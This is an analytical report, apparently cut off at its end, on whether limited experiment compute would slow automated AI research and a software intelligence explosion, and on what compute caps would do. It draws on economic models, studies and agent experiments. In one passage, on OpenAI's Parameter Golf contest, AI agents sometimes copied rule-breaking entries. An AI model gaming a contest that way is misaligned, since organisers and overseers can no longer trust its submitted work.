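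Other bills focus on the release of models. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a proposal by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would require developers above a compute threshold to submit models for government testing before selling them. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would also set up testing before deployment, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). A developer could run thousands of small experiments without being covered by either plan.

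In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain precursor traits, and pause advanced AI development. It has not become law. Reason magazine reported in November that Casar wanted the next Congress to prioritise a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. Such a ban could apply to automated research whatever the size of the training runs, but its drafters would have to decide how much AI involvement to allow.

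## Does experiment compute hold back automated research?

A developer that automates its research gains a lot of research labour but no chips. If AI researchers need many more experiments to be useful, the fixed supply of experiment compute will slow the feedback loop with or without a legal limit. If they can get by with smaller or better-chosen experiments, the loop could speed up a lot on the chips the developer already has. Nobody has measured which is closer to the truth, so most of the debate relies on a formula economists use for workers and machines.

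### The formula

*Y = [aE^p + (1 − a)L^p]^(1/p)*

Here Y is the pace of research, E is experiment compute and L is research labour, whether human or AI. All three equal 1 today. The weight a, between 0 and 1, reflects how much compute matters compared with labour at today's mix, and p describes how well one can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − p), measures the same thing on a different scale. It is the same for every mix of inputs, so economists call the formula a constant elasticity of substitution production function. When p is below 0, the elasticity is below 1 and the inputs are complements, so a shortage of one limits the pace of research however much there is of the other.

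If a is 0.5, compute stays at 1 and p is −1, the formula becomes Y = 1/(0.5 + 0.5/L). Ten times as much labour then makes research 1.8 times as fast. Even unlimited labour only doubles the speed, because it shrinks 0.5/L to zero but leaves the other 0.5 unchanged. If p is −0.2 instead, unlimited labour makes research 32 times as fast.

| p | Elasticity | Speed with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labour |
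|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.2 | 32 | no ceiling |

At ten times the labour, the speeds for most values of p are close together, but they differ enormously at the amounts of labour that automation might supply. Past data from a company whose workforce grew tenfold are therefore a poor guide to what happens after automation. The last column shows only a maximum speed. Once a developer gets close to that maximum, adding AI researchers no longer makes up for ideas becoming harder to find, and progress slows.

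The ceiling also depends on a. If companies divide their money efficiently, a should equal compute's share of research spending. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, which would put a near two thirds. The ceiling at p = −0.2 would then be 7.6 instead of 32.

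Most estimates of p come from other parts of the economy. Researchers at Epoch AI took an elasticity of 0.7 from a study of US manufacturing, which corresponds to a p of about −0.4. They concluded that a software-driven acceleration would end before efficiency improved tenfold, according to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The same note gives a range of −1.2 to −0.15 for economic estimates of p, which would put the ceiling between about 2 and about 100.

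### Evidence from four AI companies

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity for AI research itself. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for various years between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and they looked at how much companies increased their compute per employee in response. If the price of labour relative to compute doubles, a company with an elasticity of 2 will use four times as much compute per employee, but one with an elasticity of 0.5 will use only 1.4 times as much.

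The estimated elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 2.58 when raw compute is counted. At that value, the two would be good substitutes, and a large AI workforce could make up for a shortage of chips.

Whitfill and Wu then counted near-frontier experiments instead, meaning experiments close in size to a company's largest training runs. They calculated how many a company could run by dividing its research compute by its training compute. A company that trains bigger models may need bigger experiments, because a method that works on a small model can fail on a large one. This time the estimated elasticity was −0.10. In theory an elasticity cannot be negative, but the margin of error includes zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that adding researchers without adding near-frontier experiments achieves nothing.

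The answer changes because the input gets cheaper under one method and more expensive under the other. Suppose the price of a FLOP halves while training runs grow tenfold. Raw compute now costs half as much, but a near-frontier experiment costs five times as much. Under both methods, the companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. If compute was getting cheaper, they must have been buying much more of it, as they would if it could replace staff. The same growing share would suggest that they could not do without experiments if those were getting more expensive.

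The feedback loop depends heavily on whether the elasticity is above or below 1. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the quality of algorithms, A, improves at a rate of θA^φF^λ, where F is the output of the formula above, φ describes how past discoveries affect the difficulty of new ones, λ accounts for duplicated work and θ is a constant. If the elasticity is above 1, F keeps growing as the AI workforce grows, and progress explodes if φ + λ is more than 1, which Whitfill and Wu consider possible. If the elasticity is below 1, F hits a ceiling, and progress explodes only if φ is above 1. In that case, a fixed number of human researchers could also set off an explosion, which they find fairly implausible.

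Neither estimate is reliable. The raw-compute estimate uses better data, but adjusting for the size of training runs changed the result completely, which should not have happened if the raw-compute estimate were correct. The weakest number in both is research compute. Whitfill and Wu set it to a third of training compute for every company and year, based on one press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Epoch AI has since estimated that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research compute that year as on final training runs. A wrong ratio would not affect the estimates if it were equally wrong every year, but nobody knows whether the true ratio stayed constant. The assumption also fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, so the study has no variation in the input that Whitfill and Wu conclude is essential. Both also worked on the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which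 calls these findings inconclusive.

MiniMax and Z.ai spend heavily on experiments, which hints that experiments are hard to avoid. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* takes this as a sign that companies still need to run experiments even when they copy the leading labs.

### Why the ceiling may be high

Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought note, thinks estimates from factories exaggerate the bottleneck. They come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas automation could change it by several orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of hiring more workers, not smarter or faster ones. He cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster a company would progress if all its researchers went from the level of its median employee to that of its best. Their median guess was six times as fast.

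Estimates of p over longer periods tend to be closer to zero, possibly because industries eventually reorganise to use whatever they have most of. A manufacturer might need years or decades to do this. Davidson argues that millions of fast AI researchers could reorganise AI research in days or weeks. They could run smaller experiments, which have no equivalent in a washing-machine factory. They could also design experiments better, stop unpromising ones early and optimise every piece of software involved.

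For these reasons he finds it implausible that unlimited, maximally intelligent labour would speed up progress less than tenfold, and he doubts that this ceiling is below 30-fold. He concludes that p is most likely between −0.2 and 0. This range comes from his own reasoning and conversations with AI researchers, and he acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling. He sets a at 0.5 throughout, and a higher weight on compute would lower all his ceilings.

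His strongest point is that research needs experiments, and better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. The supplies of labour and experiments then both grow while the number of chips stays the same.

If only near-frontier experiments count, efficiency gains don't ease the compute limit, because developers normally use them to make their largest models better, not smaller. Davidson replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the past ten years, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell. If those experiments were a true bottleneck, Davidson argues, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and it did not. This is decent evidence against a hard limit,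 although a growing workforce may have hidden a softer one.

Davidson also argues that a shortage of experiment compute stops progress only if it blocks every way of improving AI. Developers have several, such as generating better training data or building better software around an existing model, and some need less experiment compute than others.

### A company with slower researchers

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland imagine three companies that each use 10 million H100-years of compute in total. NormalCorp, which resembles a future leading AI developer, has 4,000 researchers and engineers and works for one year. SlowCorp has 800, all as good as the median employee at a leading AI company today, and works for one week, with 500 million chips to keep its total compute the same. AutomatedCorp has 200,000 researchers, all among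 the best in the world, and works for 50 years. It represents a company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people and work for one year.

Most people would expect SlowCorp to achieve much less than NormalCorp. If so, labour matters a lot even when compute is fixed, and by the same logic AutomatedCorp should achieve much more than NormalCorp. The post's guess is that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp does, and that AutomatedCorp would progress about 20 times as fast as NormalCorp. If a is 0.5, a twentyfold speed-up requires p to be above about −0.23, so this guess is incompatible with the manufacturing estimate.

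One objection is that losing an input can hurt more than gaining it helps. A wheat farm with a hundredth of its usual water will produce very little, but a hundred times as much water will not produce a hundred times as much wheat. AI companies may have adjusted their staff and chips to each other in the same way. The post responds that the compute used for AI research grew by more than seven orders of magnitude in the 12 years after AlexNet, an influential image-recognition model. Compute remained useful throughout that growth, so it seems unlikely that today's mix of staff and chips is exactly at the point where more labour stops helping.

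Several commenters were unconvinced. One pointed out that the number of near-frontier experiments did not grow over those years. If nobody had been allowed to run an experiment larger than AlexNet, the additional chips might well have become useless because there would not have been enough people to plan experiments. Another objection in the same discussion was that small models cannot show some effects at all. Researchers who experimented only on models the size of GPT-2, from 2019, might never have discovered how to train reasoning models, because such models are too weak to reason. Another commenter guessed that developers usually test a new training method at a hundredth of the final scale or more.

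AI researchers might get around limited experiment compute by aiming for a smaller final model, trained with about 10^25 FLOP, and running many experiments near that size. They would give up perhaps three orders of magnitude of training compute, which one participant estimated was worth a little over four years of algorithmic progress. That would be worthwhile if research at the smaller scale were fast enough, but the approach would fail if the important discoveries only worked in larger models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes such discoveries as a possible compute bottleneck, but it also calls the evidence shaky and says automated researchers might overcome the problem.

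A more damaging objection to the thought experiment is that SlowCorp would have 625,000 H100s for each researcher, and nobody today would know how to use that many. It would flounder because current methods are suited to a very different ratio of people to chips. If researchers had always been this scarce, the field would have automated more of its experiments and shortened its training runs long ago. SlowCorp would still be slower than a normal company, but the commenter did not know by how much. Without that number, the argument supports some speed-up from automation but does not establish its size.

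### Limits other than compute

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has helped train open language models, expects AI to speed up research without causing an intelligence explosion. In *State of play of AI progress*, published in Interconnects in April 2025, he argued that progress was too closely tied to growing compute for a loop of AI improving AI to sustain itself. He also thought data were the main difficulty. Researchers find many improvements by examining data, building intuition and testing hunches, and AI systems are much better at raising a single score than at this kind of work.

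In his 2026 Interconnects essay *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert puts more weight on the limits of adding AI researchers. Someone who goes from no agents to three or four gains a lot, but few people can come up with useful work for 300 or 400 agents a day. He expects AI systems that manage other agents to run into the same problem. Copies of the same model also tend to produce the same ideas. He refers to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design that says the part of a job that cannot be divided limits the speed of the whole. If a tenth of the work has to happen in sequence at the old speed, adding workers can never make the job more than ten times as fast. He thinks the last bottlenecks will be the intuition of a few top researchers and the time it takes to run experiments.

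A reader's reply to the 2025 essay traces the disagreement to an assumption behind forecasts of very large speed-ups, that AI systems will be better than people at the whole job, including the messy work with data. If Lambert is right that this work is hard to automate, such systems will take longer to arrive, but that doesn't limit what they could do afterwards. Duplicated effort is a more lasting problem. In one estimate from the comments on *Slow corporations*, which assumes a harsh penalty for parallel work, having 50 times as many researchers is worth only a fivefold increase in speed. If the AI researchers also thought 50 times as fast, the increase in labour would still be huge.

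In 2025, Lambert suggested testing his view by looking at whether companies were shifting chips to customers, which they would not do if anyone could get extremely rapid progress by putting more compute into research. OpenAI's research share did fall that year, but the amount it spent on research rose. By July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Companies now seem willing to use research compute for AI labour, which Lambert had expected them to ration tightly.

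### When would acceleration sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI is already contributing enough to its own improvement for progress to keep accelerating with no growth in compute or staff. They multiply three quantities, and acceleration sustains itself if the result is above 1:

*return to research × research gain per unit of capability × capability gain from better algorithms*

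The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Efficiency and inputs have each roughly tripled every year, so the paper sets the return at 1. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a common scale. Models gain about 6.5 points each time training compute grows by a factor of 2.7, and the paper assumes that an equal gain in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. The product therefore exceeds 1 if each additional point raises research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

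The paper's rough estimate of the actual gain is 9 percent per point. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive at all. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is a compounded gain of about 9 percent per point.

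Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. METR (2026) cites a figure of about two from its own survey, which would lower the gain to roughly 4 percent per point, and recommends great caution with both numbers. Research also needs experiments as well as people, so total research output rises by a smaller factor than staff productivity. But 9 percent is an average over the whole period, and the authors believe the gain has been increasing.

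The 15 percent threshold is uncertain too. The paper assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year but also lists an estimate that it improves tenfold. With that figure and everything else unchanged, the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, and the estimated 9 percent would be enough. If research inputs have also been growing faster than assumed, as the surge in coding agents suggests, the threshold would rise again. The calculation is therefore weak evidence that self-sustaining acceleration has not begun, and it gives little idea of how far away it is.

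A shortage of experiments would reduce the research gain from each point of capability. Even if that gain passed the threshold, it could fall back below that level once AI researchers had more ideas than they could test, which would end the acceleration.

Burtsev (2026) derives a similar threshold in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*. For AI progress to become self-amplifying, AI's contribution to research productivity, minus what the development process wastes, has to exceed the rate at which further progress gets harder. In the simplest version of this model, adding compute speeds up progress but doesn't change whether the threshold is crossed, so rapid progress is poor evidence of a self-amplifying loop. Experiments still matter if a shortage of them keeps AI researchers' good ideas from reaching the next model.

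### Forecasts of a software intelligence explosion

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, gives the most detailed forecast. It starts when AI has fully automated research at one company, with each human researcher replaced by 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. It assumes that compute stays fixed and that the company never pauses for safety or legal reviews. Davidson and Houlden put the chance of more than three years of AI progress within one year at about 60 percent, and the chance of more than ten years at about 20 percent. They measure this in years of progress at the recent pace, from hardware and software combined. Because they attribute half of recent progress to software, three years of overall progress from software alone would require six years' worth of software progress.

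The model assumes an elasticity of exactly 1, so research speed has no ceiling. In it, software progress becomes 2 to 32 times as fast when automation arrives, with a median of 8. These estimates are based partly on a survey of five researchers, whose guesses for the speed-up in overall progress ranged from 2 to 20. With p at −0.4 and a at 0.5, 900 times the labour would make research less than five times as fast, so the median speed-up of 8 would be impossible.

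After that initial jump, progress accelerates only if *r*, the measure of returns to research effort in Forethought's toy model, is above 1. Davidson and Houlden start from the image-recognition estimate of 1.4 and raise it to about 4, mainly because better software makes AI researchers more capable as well as more numerous. They then lower it to 3 because experiment compute is no longer growing, to 1.7 because researchers can't explore larger hardware, and to 1.2 because returns will probably get worse. A slightly larger deduction for experiment compute would therefore turn their central case into a slowdown. They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

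In an earlier Forethought note, Davidson estimated a 10 to 40 percent chance that software alone could increase effective training compute 100,000-fold in less than a year. Doubling an algorithm's efficiency counts as doubling the number of chips in this measure. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so a 100,000-fold increase would be about five years of progress, and the two forecasts roughly agree.

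Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models research as a large set of tasks, some of which only people can do at first. An explosion requires both the share of tasks AI can do and the amount of work it does per chip to improve fast enough. If AI can do more tasks but becomes no more efficient, the same chips have to cover more work. Efficiency gains alone are not enough either, because the tasks that only people can do still slow the research. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of research effort doubles the efficiency measure about 1.07 times, barely above the 1 needed, with a 95 percent range of 0.45 to 2.52. The corresponding figure for capability is 3.45, which leaves a wider margin. An explosion occurs in 49 percent of the simulations.

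"Compute" in Tadepalli's model means the chips that run AI researchers, and the paper excludes bottlenecks in experiment or training compute. The 49 percent is best understood, then, as the chance of an explosion if experiments are not the limiting factor. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) instead assume that compute, not labour, is the main constraint, which rules out a software-only explosion from the start. Forecasts in this field depend heavily on an assumption about experiment compute that nobody has tested.

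Forecasts that don't depend on the formula are also uncertain. In August 2025 METR asked experts and superforecasters (people with a strong forecasting record) whether the growth of effective compute would triple in speed by 2029. The experts' median answer was a 20 percent chance and the superforecasters' was 8 percent. In May 2026 Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60 percent chance that some AI system would be able to build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. Such a system would remove the shortage of human labour, but it is unclear how much faster research would go.

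### Experiments that could settle it

An AI company could test this most directly by randomly assigning different amounts of labour and experiment compute to its teams and comparing what they discover. Companies normally give the most chips to their best teams and most promising projects, so a comparison without random assignment would exaggerate the value of compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this test but note that it would be expensive. A cheaper version would vary the amount of AI labour instead of the number of people.

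AI labour would also make it easier to distinguish a p of −0.2 from a p of 0. As the table above shows, even making a team ten times as large would barely separate the two. A thousandfold increase would, and only AI systems could supply it. A company could reach the same ratio of labour to compute by giving a team a thousandth of its usual compute, and the formula gives the same relative result. But the team would then be working far from the frontier, so the result would not show whether near-frontier experiments are essential.

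The easiest approach would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. The AI 2027 forecasters, who wrote a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, have already asked AI researchers a similar question. According to Forethought, those researchers thought that a tenfold cut in compute would slow their work by 40 percent. The formula with a at 0.5 and p at 0 predicts a slowdown of 68 percent, and a negative p predicts a larger one. The interviews therefore suggest that compute matters less than these models assume, although the large share of research budgets spent on compute suggests that it matters more.

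Developers could also help by publishing how much they spend on experiments, on staff and on running AI researchers. In their September 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues still listed the randomised trials among their requests to AI companies.

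## How much progress is possible with little compute?

The amount of compute that past discoveries took also helps in judging what a limit would do. Many of the methods in today's language models came out of small experiments. However, the most valuable methods tend to give their largest gains in large models, and a small experiment doesn't always reveal which methods those are.

### The compute behind 36 innovations

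*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or in DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, Barnett estimated the total FLOP used to train all the models in the paper that introduced it. Where that paper gave enough detail, he also calculated the combined speed of the chips.

The transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips. Eight Nvidia H100s could repeat that training in about three and a half hours at 40 percent utilisation. ZeRO, which spreads a model's memory needs over many chips, took almost no FLOP but required hardware as fast as about 50 H100s. It leaves the mathematics of training unchanged, so its inventors could test it without training a whole model. Nine of the 36 innovations used negligible FLOP,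 mostly for this reason. At the other extreme, the experiments that introduced multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several words ahead, used almost 4 × 10^23 FLOP.

Barnett then found that a FLOP cap equal to the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-2 would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, as would a hardware cap of eight H100s. He concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically and would need support from other measures, such as legal frameworks.

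The compute behind new innovations is growing quickly, though. Excluding innovations that used negligible FLOP, total FLOP rose 2.53-fold a year and hardware speed rose 2.14-fold. Computing performance per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper chips explain only part of the growth. If the trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will need about 10^24 FLOP and hardware equivalent to roughly 1,000 H100s. That is still 10 to 100 times less than developers used to train leading models in 2025.

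Sorting Barnett's list by date shows how much the result depends on older work. This table uses a cap of 2 × 10^21 FLOP, which would have allowed 21 of the 36:

| Introduced | Innovations | Allowed under the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2022 | 15 | 13 |
| 2022–2023 | 13 | 8 |
| 2024 | 8 | 0 |

The hardware result is weaker because only 23 of the innovations have a hardware figure, and none of the eight from 2024 does. Eight H100s at 40 percent utilisation would have needed between eight months and almost four years to run the experiments behind seven of those eight innovations. The cap would have ruled out nine of the 23 innovations with a figure, but seven of those nine are methods for training on many chips at once, which a developer with only eight chips would hardly need.

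### Compute used and compute needed

Barnett's totals leave out failed experiments, the earlier work each paper built on, and later tests of whether a method still works in larger models. They also leave out everything OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep secret, and all training after pre-training, including reinforcement learning. The true compute behind each innovation is therefore higher, perhaps much higher.

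But the researchers may not have needed all the compute they used, since people with plenty of chips have little reason to save compute. They could run experiments that use less compute under a cap, or keep the same chips running for longer. They might also look for different innovations that take little compute to develop and suit smaller models.

The failure rate, which nobody outside the labs knows, matters a lot for a large developer. The million chips in the earlier example perform about 9.5 × 10^27 FLOP a year. If a cap left the company 1 percent of that for research, it could still run 95 projects a year at 10^24 FLOP each, the size that Barnett's trend predicts for 2028. The cap would hardly matter if every project succeeded, but if only one in a hundred did, the company would make about one such discovery a year.

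Counting innovations also treats them all as equally important, so a slightly better way of splitting text into pieces counts as much as the transformer. Barnett suggests weighting each innovation by how much it improved models, and other researchers have tried to measure these improvements.

### Methods that pay off at scale

The usual measure of progress is compute-equivalent gain. If a new method reaches the same performance with a third of the compute, its gain is 3. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley et al., 2025) calls a method compute-independent if its gain is similar at every scale, and compute-dependent if it has little effect on small models, or even harms them, but helps large ones a lot.

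Researchers tested several methods on two small language models, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The methods included layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range, and rotary embeddings, which encode how far apart words are. They also included sparse attention, which lets each word draw on only some of the earlier words, and multi-query attention, which saves memory by sharing stored information between parts of the model.

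| Method | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

A researcher who had only the smaller model would probably have dropped both attention methods, because they made its training less efficient. Training the larger model was almost as efficient with them as without them. The experiments didn't include any larger models, so the evidence that such methods help at scale comes from other papers. From those, Sanderson and colleagues estimate a 20- to 50-fold gain for the transformer and a 7- to 11-fold gain for mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each word. Multi-query attention mainly helps after training, when it lets a model write text about 12 times as fast, which matters more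 as models grow.

The supposedly compute-independent methods (layer normalisation, rotary embeddings and a faster implementation of attention) had a combined gain of 3.5 in the smaller model but only 1.8 in the larger one. Two model sizes are too few to show whether the gain would keep shrinking, but methods that look good in small experiments may be less useful at the frontier.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) looked at a longer period. An earlier estimate put the improvement in pre-training efficiency between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues removed well-known innovations from a small transformer to see how much each contributed, and all of them together accounted for less than a tenfold gain.

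They then compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design that processes text one word at a time. A transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher one. The gap widens as compute grows because added compute improves a transformer more than an LSTM. If the trend is extended to 2023 training budgets, switching from an LSTM to an early form of transformer reduces the compute needed 352-fold.

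Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data, multiplies the gain by 3.7, and everything else in the analysis multiplies it by another 2.6. The total gain is about 3,360-fold. Measured in doublings, 88 percent of it comes from the two changes whose benefits depend on scale. For models trained with 10^16 FLOP, the total gain may have been only 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware over a decade.

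Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, attributes an even higher share of past gains to compute-dependent methods, perhaps 99 percent. He worked on the study with Sanderson, but its training-efficiency estimates imply 86 to 89 percent when counted in doublings, close to the figure from Gundlach and colleagues.

The agreement is encouraging, but the numbers are uncertain. Epoch AI criticised an earlier version of the study by Gundlach and colleagues for extrapolating across five orders of magnitude of compute, and the revised version still extrapolates across a similar range. If the gap between LSTMs and transformers stopped widening somewhere in that range, the 352-fold figure would be far too high.

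### Finding such methods with small experiments

A method that is useful mainly in large models can take little compute to discover. In the paper that introduced it, the transformer beat the best earlier English-to-German translation system while using about 23 times less training compute. Its inventors could see that it was promising without training a large model, although most of its value came later, when developers trained much larger ones.

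Chinchilla scaling was much harder to find. Researchers had derived an earlier rule from small models, where the two rules perform about equally well, and the earlier rule only becomes wasteful in larger models. The experiments in the paper that corrected it used about 10^23 FLOP, or about a year of computing on eight H100s. Later work traced the error partly to avoidable mistakes, such as leaving some parameters out of the count, so careful small experiments might have revealed it.

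Gundlach and colleagues warn that limits on compute could keep researchers from discovering such methods as well as benefiting from them. Yet they detected the transformer's advantage using models with fewer than 30 million parameters. A researcher can train several small models of different sizes and check whether a method's gain grows with model size. But this is easier with hindsight, and a trend among small models may not continue in large ones.

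Davidson's evidence against a hard limit was that progress continued while near-frontier experiments became rarer. Josephson replies that medium-sized experiments are probably enough. A test on dozens or hundreds of H100s is small for a leading lab but large compared with what anyone could run a few years ago, and it may be big enough to reveal which methods improve with scale. If he is right, a limit on compute would have to restrict medium-sized experiments, and not only the largest ones, to slow discovery much.

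### Better data

Only four of the 36 innovations in Barnett's catalogue concern data or how models split up text, and Gundlach and colleagues did not run experiments on data. This may be a serious gap. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of public model designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025. With 10^19 FLOP per model, newer data improved efficiency 12-fold and newer designs 3.7-fold.

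Eight H100s could train one of these models in about an hour, so this kind of research is possible even under a very tight compute cap. It also suits automated researchers, which can filter a text collection in many ways, train a small model on each version and keep the best.

However, the gains may not carry over to large models. Useless text takes up a small model's limited capacity, while a large model can learn from a lot of mediocre text without much harm. Strict filtering can even hurt a large model, because it leaves so little text that the model has to train on the same pages dozens of times. Most of the collections were also selected from the same archive of web pages, and there is a limit to how much people can improve the selection. Patel and Han think better designs contributed mainly by making very large training runs possible, which an experiment with small models can't measure.

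### Developers with fewer chips

DeepSeek is the usual example of progress with limited compute. The final training run for DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, while Meta used 30.8 million hours on faster H100s for the largest Llama 3.1 model, which performed no better. But DeepSeek had little compute only compared with the leaders. The same run would have taken 40 years on eight of its chips. Its multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs, has the third-highest FLOP total in Barnett's catalogue. DeepSeek is therefore evidence of what a developer can do with perhaps a tenth of the leaders' compute, but it is little evidence of what is possible under a far tighter cap.

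Developers with less compute also depend on those with more. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI considered three ways for developers with less compute to keep up: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods and training on the output of the leaders' models. A shortage of chips may push these developers to take more risks on new methods, but the leaders can run more experiments and probably hire the best researchers. Many of the most important methods, including the transformer and reasoning models, came from Google and OpenAI.

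Companies can save a lot of work by copying each other's advances. Several released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, some trained with several times less compute. However, the leading companies can copy too, and they keep making progress while others catch up.

Training on a stronger model's output, often called distillation, is the most useful of the three to a company that is behind. Developers have transferred much of the ability of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 to smaller models by training them on about 4 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of its output. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training on Claude's output, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens of it. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can make up for a several-fold shortage of compute but not a tenfold one.

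These companies' progress therefore overstates what the whole industry could do under a limit. If every developer had a tenth of its current research compute, none of them could copy a leader with ten times more compute. They could still distil their own older models into smaller ones, but that mostly reduces the compute needed to run abilities they already have.

### AI researchers on small budgets

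In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, let an AI agent try to speed up the training of a small language model. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. When Karpathy applied them to a somewhat larger model, it trained 11 percent faster. Critics said that companies had been automating this kind of search for years. Karpathy replied that older systems were far weaker than his agent, which could write any code and learn from earlier results. He expects the big labs to use groups of agents to tune small models and then test the best ideas at increasingly large scales. A compute limit would most affect those larger tests.

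Other groups got similar results with more agents. In *AutoScientists* (2026), nine agents sharing one H100 found seven improvements to a small model that had to train in five minutes. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), an agent removed a software bottleneck, and later proposals used the time saved to train on more text. Some of these gains depend heavily on the time limit. One of the seven improvements in *AutoScientists* nearly doubled the number of parameters, which mostly shows what model size suits five minutes of training on one chip.

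In the largest test of this kind, a public contest, participants had ten minutes on eight H100s to train the best language model that would fit in 16 megabytes, including its code. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* (2026) reports that over 1,000 people made more than 2,000 submissions in eight weeks, and that the vast majority of participants used AI agents. Some submissions contained new ideas, but many were small changes to the leading entries, and agents sometimes copied entries that broke the rules.

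The contest also shows that research using small experiments can take a lot of compute in total. Running 2,000 submissions once takes about 2,700 chip-hours. A sponsor provided $1 million of compute, enough for about 330,000 chip-hours at $3 each, or over 100 times as much. Participants may not have used it all, but a cap on the size of each run would do little to limit the total.

The most impressive result is in *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang et al., 2026). Four Claude Opus 5.5 agents, each with eight chips, spent 104 hours training a small pre-trained model from Alibaba's Qwen family to follow instructions, solve problems and write code, without research advice from people. On tests the agents never saw, the model's score rose from 9.2 to 48.2, about the same as the 47.9 scored by Qwen's own instruction-following version. The project cost about $11,800 and would have taken about 16 days on eight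 chips.

One agent noticed that its model got stuck repeating itself when it always chose the most likely next word, as most of the tests required. The model's training used random choices, which rarely caused the problem, so training didn't fix it. So the agent had the model always choose the most likely word in a quarter of its practice attempts. With this change and a new set of practice problems, the score on the agents' own tests rose from 49.7 to 57.3.

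But most of the work was combining known methods, and it relied on expensive work by others. Qwen had already done the pre-training, and much of the public data came from stronger models. The result was also well below Qwen's best reasoning model of the same size, which scored 63.0. Progress also quickly became expensive. The agents spent $2,400 to reach about 60 points on their own tests, and about $8,000 to gain the next six.

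Running the agents made up only 9 percent of the cost, and the rest went to chips for their experiments. The agents spent 87 percent of their time waiting for results, while the chips sat idle waiting for an agent less than 1 percent of the time. More agents on the same chips could therefore have helped only by choosing better experiments. Four copies of the same model were not very good at this. All four picked the same main source of training data within the first hour and tried few alternatives afterwards.

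## What would limiting the compute that runs AI researchers do?

A limit on inference for internal research would limit how many AI researchers could run, without directly restricting their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues treat inference and experiment compute as separate inputs to research, either of which could become a bottleneck. The effect of an inference limit depends on how many AI researchers each chip can run, and that number is rising quickly.

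### From chips to researchers

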